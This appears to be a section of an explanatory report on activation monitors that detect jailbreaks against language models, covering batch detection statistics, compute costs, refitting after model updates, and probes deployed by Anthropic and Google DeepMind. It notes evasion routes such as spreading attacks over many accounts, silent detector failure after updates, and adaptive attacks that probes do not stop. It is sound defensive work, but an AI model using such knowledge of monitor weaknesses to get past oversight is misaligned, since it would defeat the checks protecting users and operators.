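In the Gaussian example from earlier, suppose attacks shift 4,096-dimensional activations by five standard deviations in one direction, and the operator compares the batch's average activation with the harmless average. To detect the attacks half the time at a 1% false positive rate, the operator needs a batch of about 84,000 prompts if 1% are attacks, and about 8.4 million if 0.1% are. If the operator knew the direction of the shift, about 2,200 prompts would be enough at the 1% attack rate and about 217,000 at the 0.1% rate.

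The ICML test is adaptive, meaning it searches the activations for features that distinguish the batch from the reference set. This could recover part of the advantage of knowing the direction. On a collection of jailbreaks against Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. Unlike a single number for the whole batch, the features also help a reviewer find the suspicious prompts.

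The jailbreaks formed two groups along nearly perpendicular directions, one for direct requests and one for requests inside a scaffold such as a role-play. The same two groups appeared in harmless data. A batch could therefore look anomalous because more people than usual were writing harmless role-plays, so someone still has to investigate an alarm.

Grouping prompts by account reduces the dilution. If half of one user's prompts are attacks, a batch test needs only about 34 prompts by the calculation above, even when the direction is unknown. An attacker can respond by spreading the search over many accounts. A batch test also has to wait for the batch to fill, so the model may already have answered some of the attacks.

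### Running costs and refitting

Scoring activations takes little compute. Computing a full Mahalanobis distance in 4,096 dimensions takes about 34 million arithmetic operations, and Llama 3 8B uses about 16 billion to process one token. Scoring a prompt once, at its last token, therefore adds about 0.2% of the compute needed to process one token. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

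The other models in the system use most of the compute. The MOOD monitor with both anomaly scores runs a guard model and a perplexity model over every conversation. Anthropic's cascade cut the compute its safeguards use to 3.5% of what the previous system needed, because only a small share of traffic reaches the compute-heavy classifier.

Review and maintenance cost people's time. When a company updates the protected model, its activations change, and a detector that reads them may fail without any visible error. Even a 5% growth in variance in every direction could raise the false positive rate from 1% to almost 50%, as in the earlier calculation. The operator should therefore treat any new version of the model as a new model:

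1. Run the stored reference prompts through the new version and record their activations.
2. Refit the detector, including any sparse autoencoder it uses.
3. Set the threshold again on harmless prompts kept out of the fit.
4. Measure recall on stored attacks before the new version goes into use.

The operator needs to keep the text of the reference prompts, because a new model requires new reference activations. If the prompts come from users, the operator also needs permission to store them. Changing the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation can also make the stored activations outdated, because the last token's activation depends on everything before it.

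Refitting the detector takes little compute for a company whose chatbot has millions of users, since a reference set of 206,000 prompts with 200 tokens each has only about 41 million tokens. Checking that the old layer and settings still work takes more care and requires harmful examples.

### What laboratories have deployed

Two laboratories published detailed accounts of activation monitors for their own products in January 2026, and both use supervised probes.

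Anthropic uses a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its designers trained this kind of probe on exchanges that another classifier had scored for harmfulness. The probe combines activations from all layers and produces a score at every token while the model writes, so the system can stop a reply partway through. A running average keeps a single high score from triggering an alarm. In tests on an earlier Claude model, probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through.

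In December 2025, Anthropic tested the full system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, which records the requests a system would refuse without actually refusing them. Paid testers then spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the system, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. Safe-only detectors have not been tested against determined attackers for nearly as long.

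Google DeepMind researchers trained probes on labelled attacks and harmless prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They report that their findings informed the probes now running in Google's public Gemini products, but that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Neither paper describes a safe-only detector in use. Such a detector would have difficulty with cyberattacks because, as the Gemini researchers point out, harmful requests closely resemble the everyday questions of people who defend computer systems. Both laboratories also targeted a specific kind of harm and could produce labelled examples of it, so they had much less reason to do without labels.

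Supervised probes have trouble with unfamiliar traffic too. Google's researchers found that probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on very long ones, and that one common design raised too many false alarms on these long prompts. They changed how the probe combines scores from different tokens so that averaging would not hide a short harmful passage. They also found that probes needed varied training data as well as a better design.

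These two papers don't show what other companies use, or what Anthropic and Google have added since January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues mention that OpenAI also screens traffic in two stages, starting with a fast topic classifier that checks whether a conversation is about biology, but they don't say whether this classifier reads activations.
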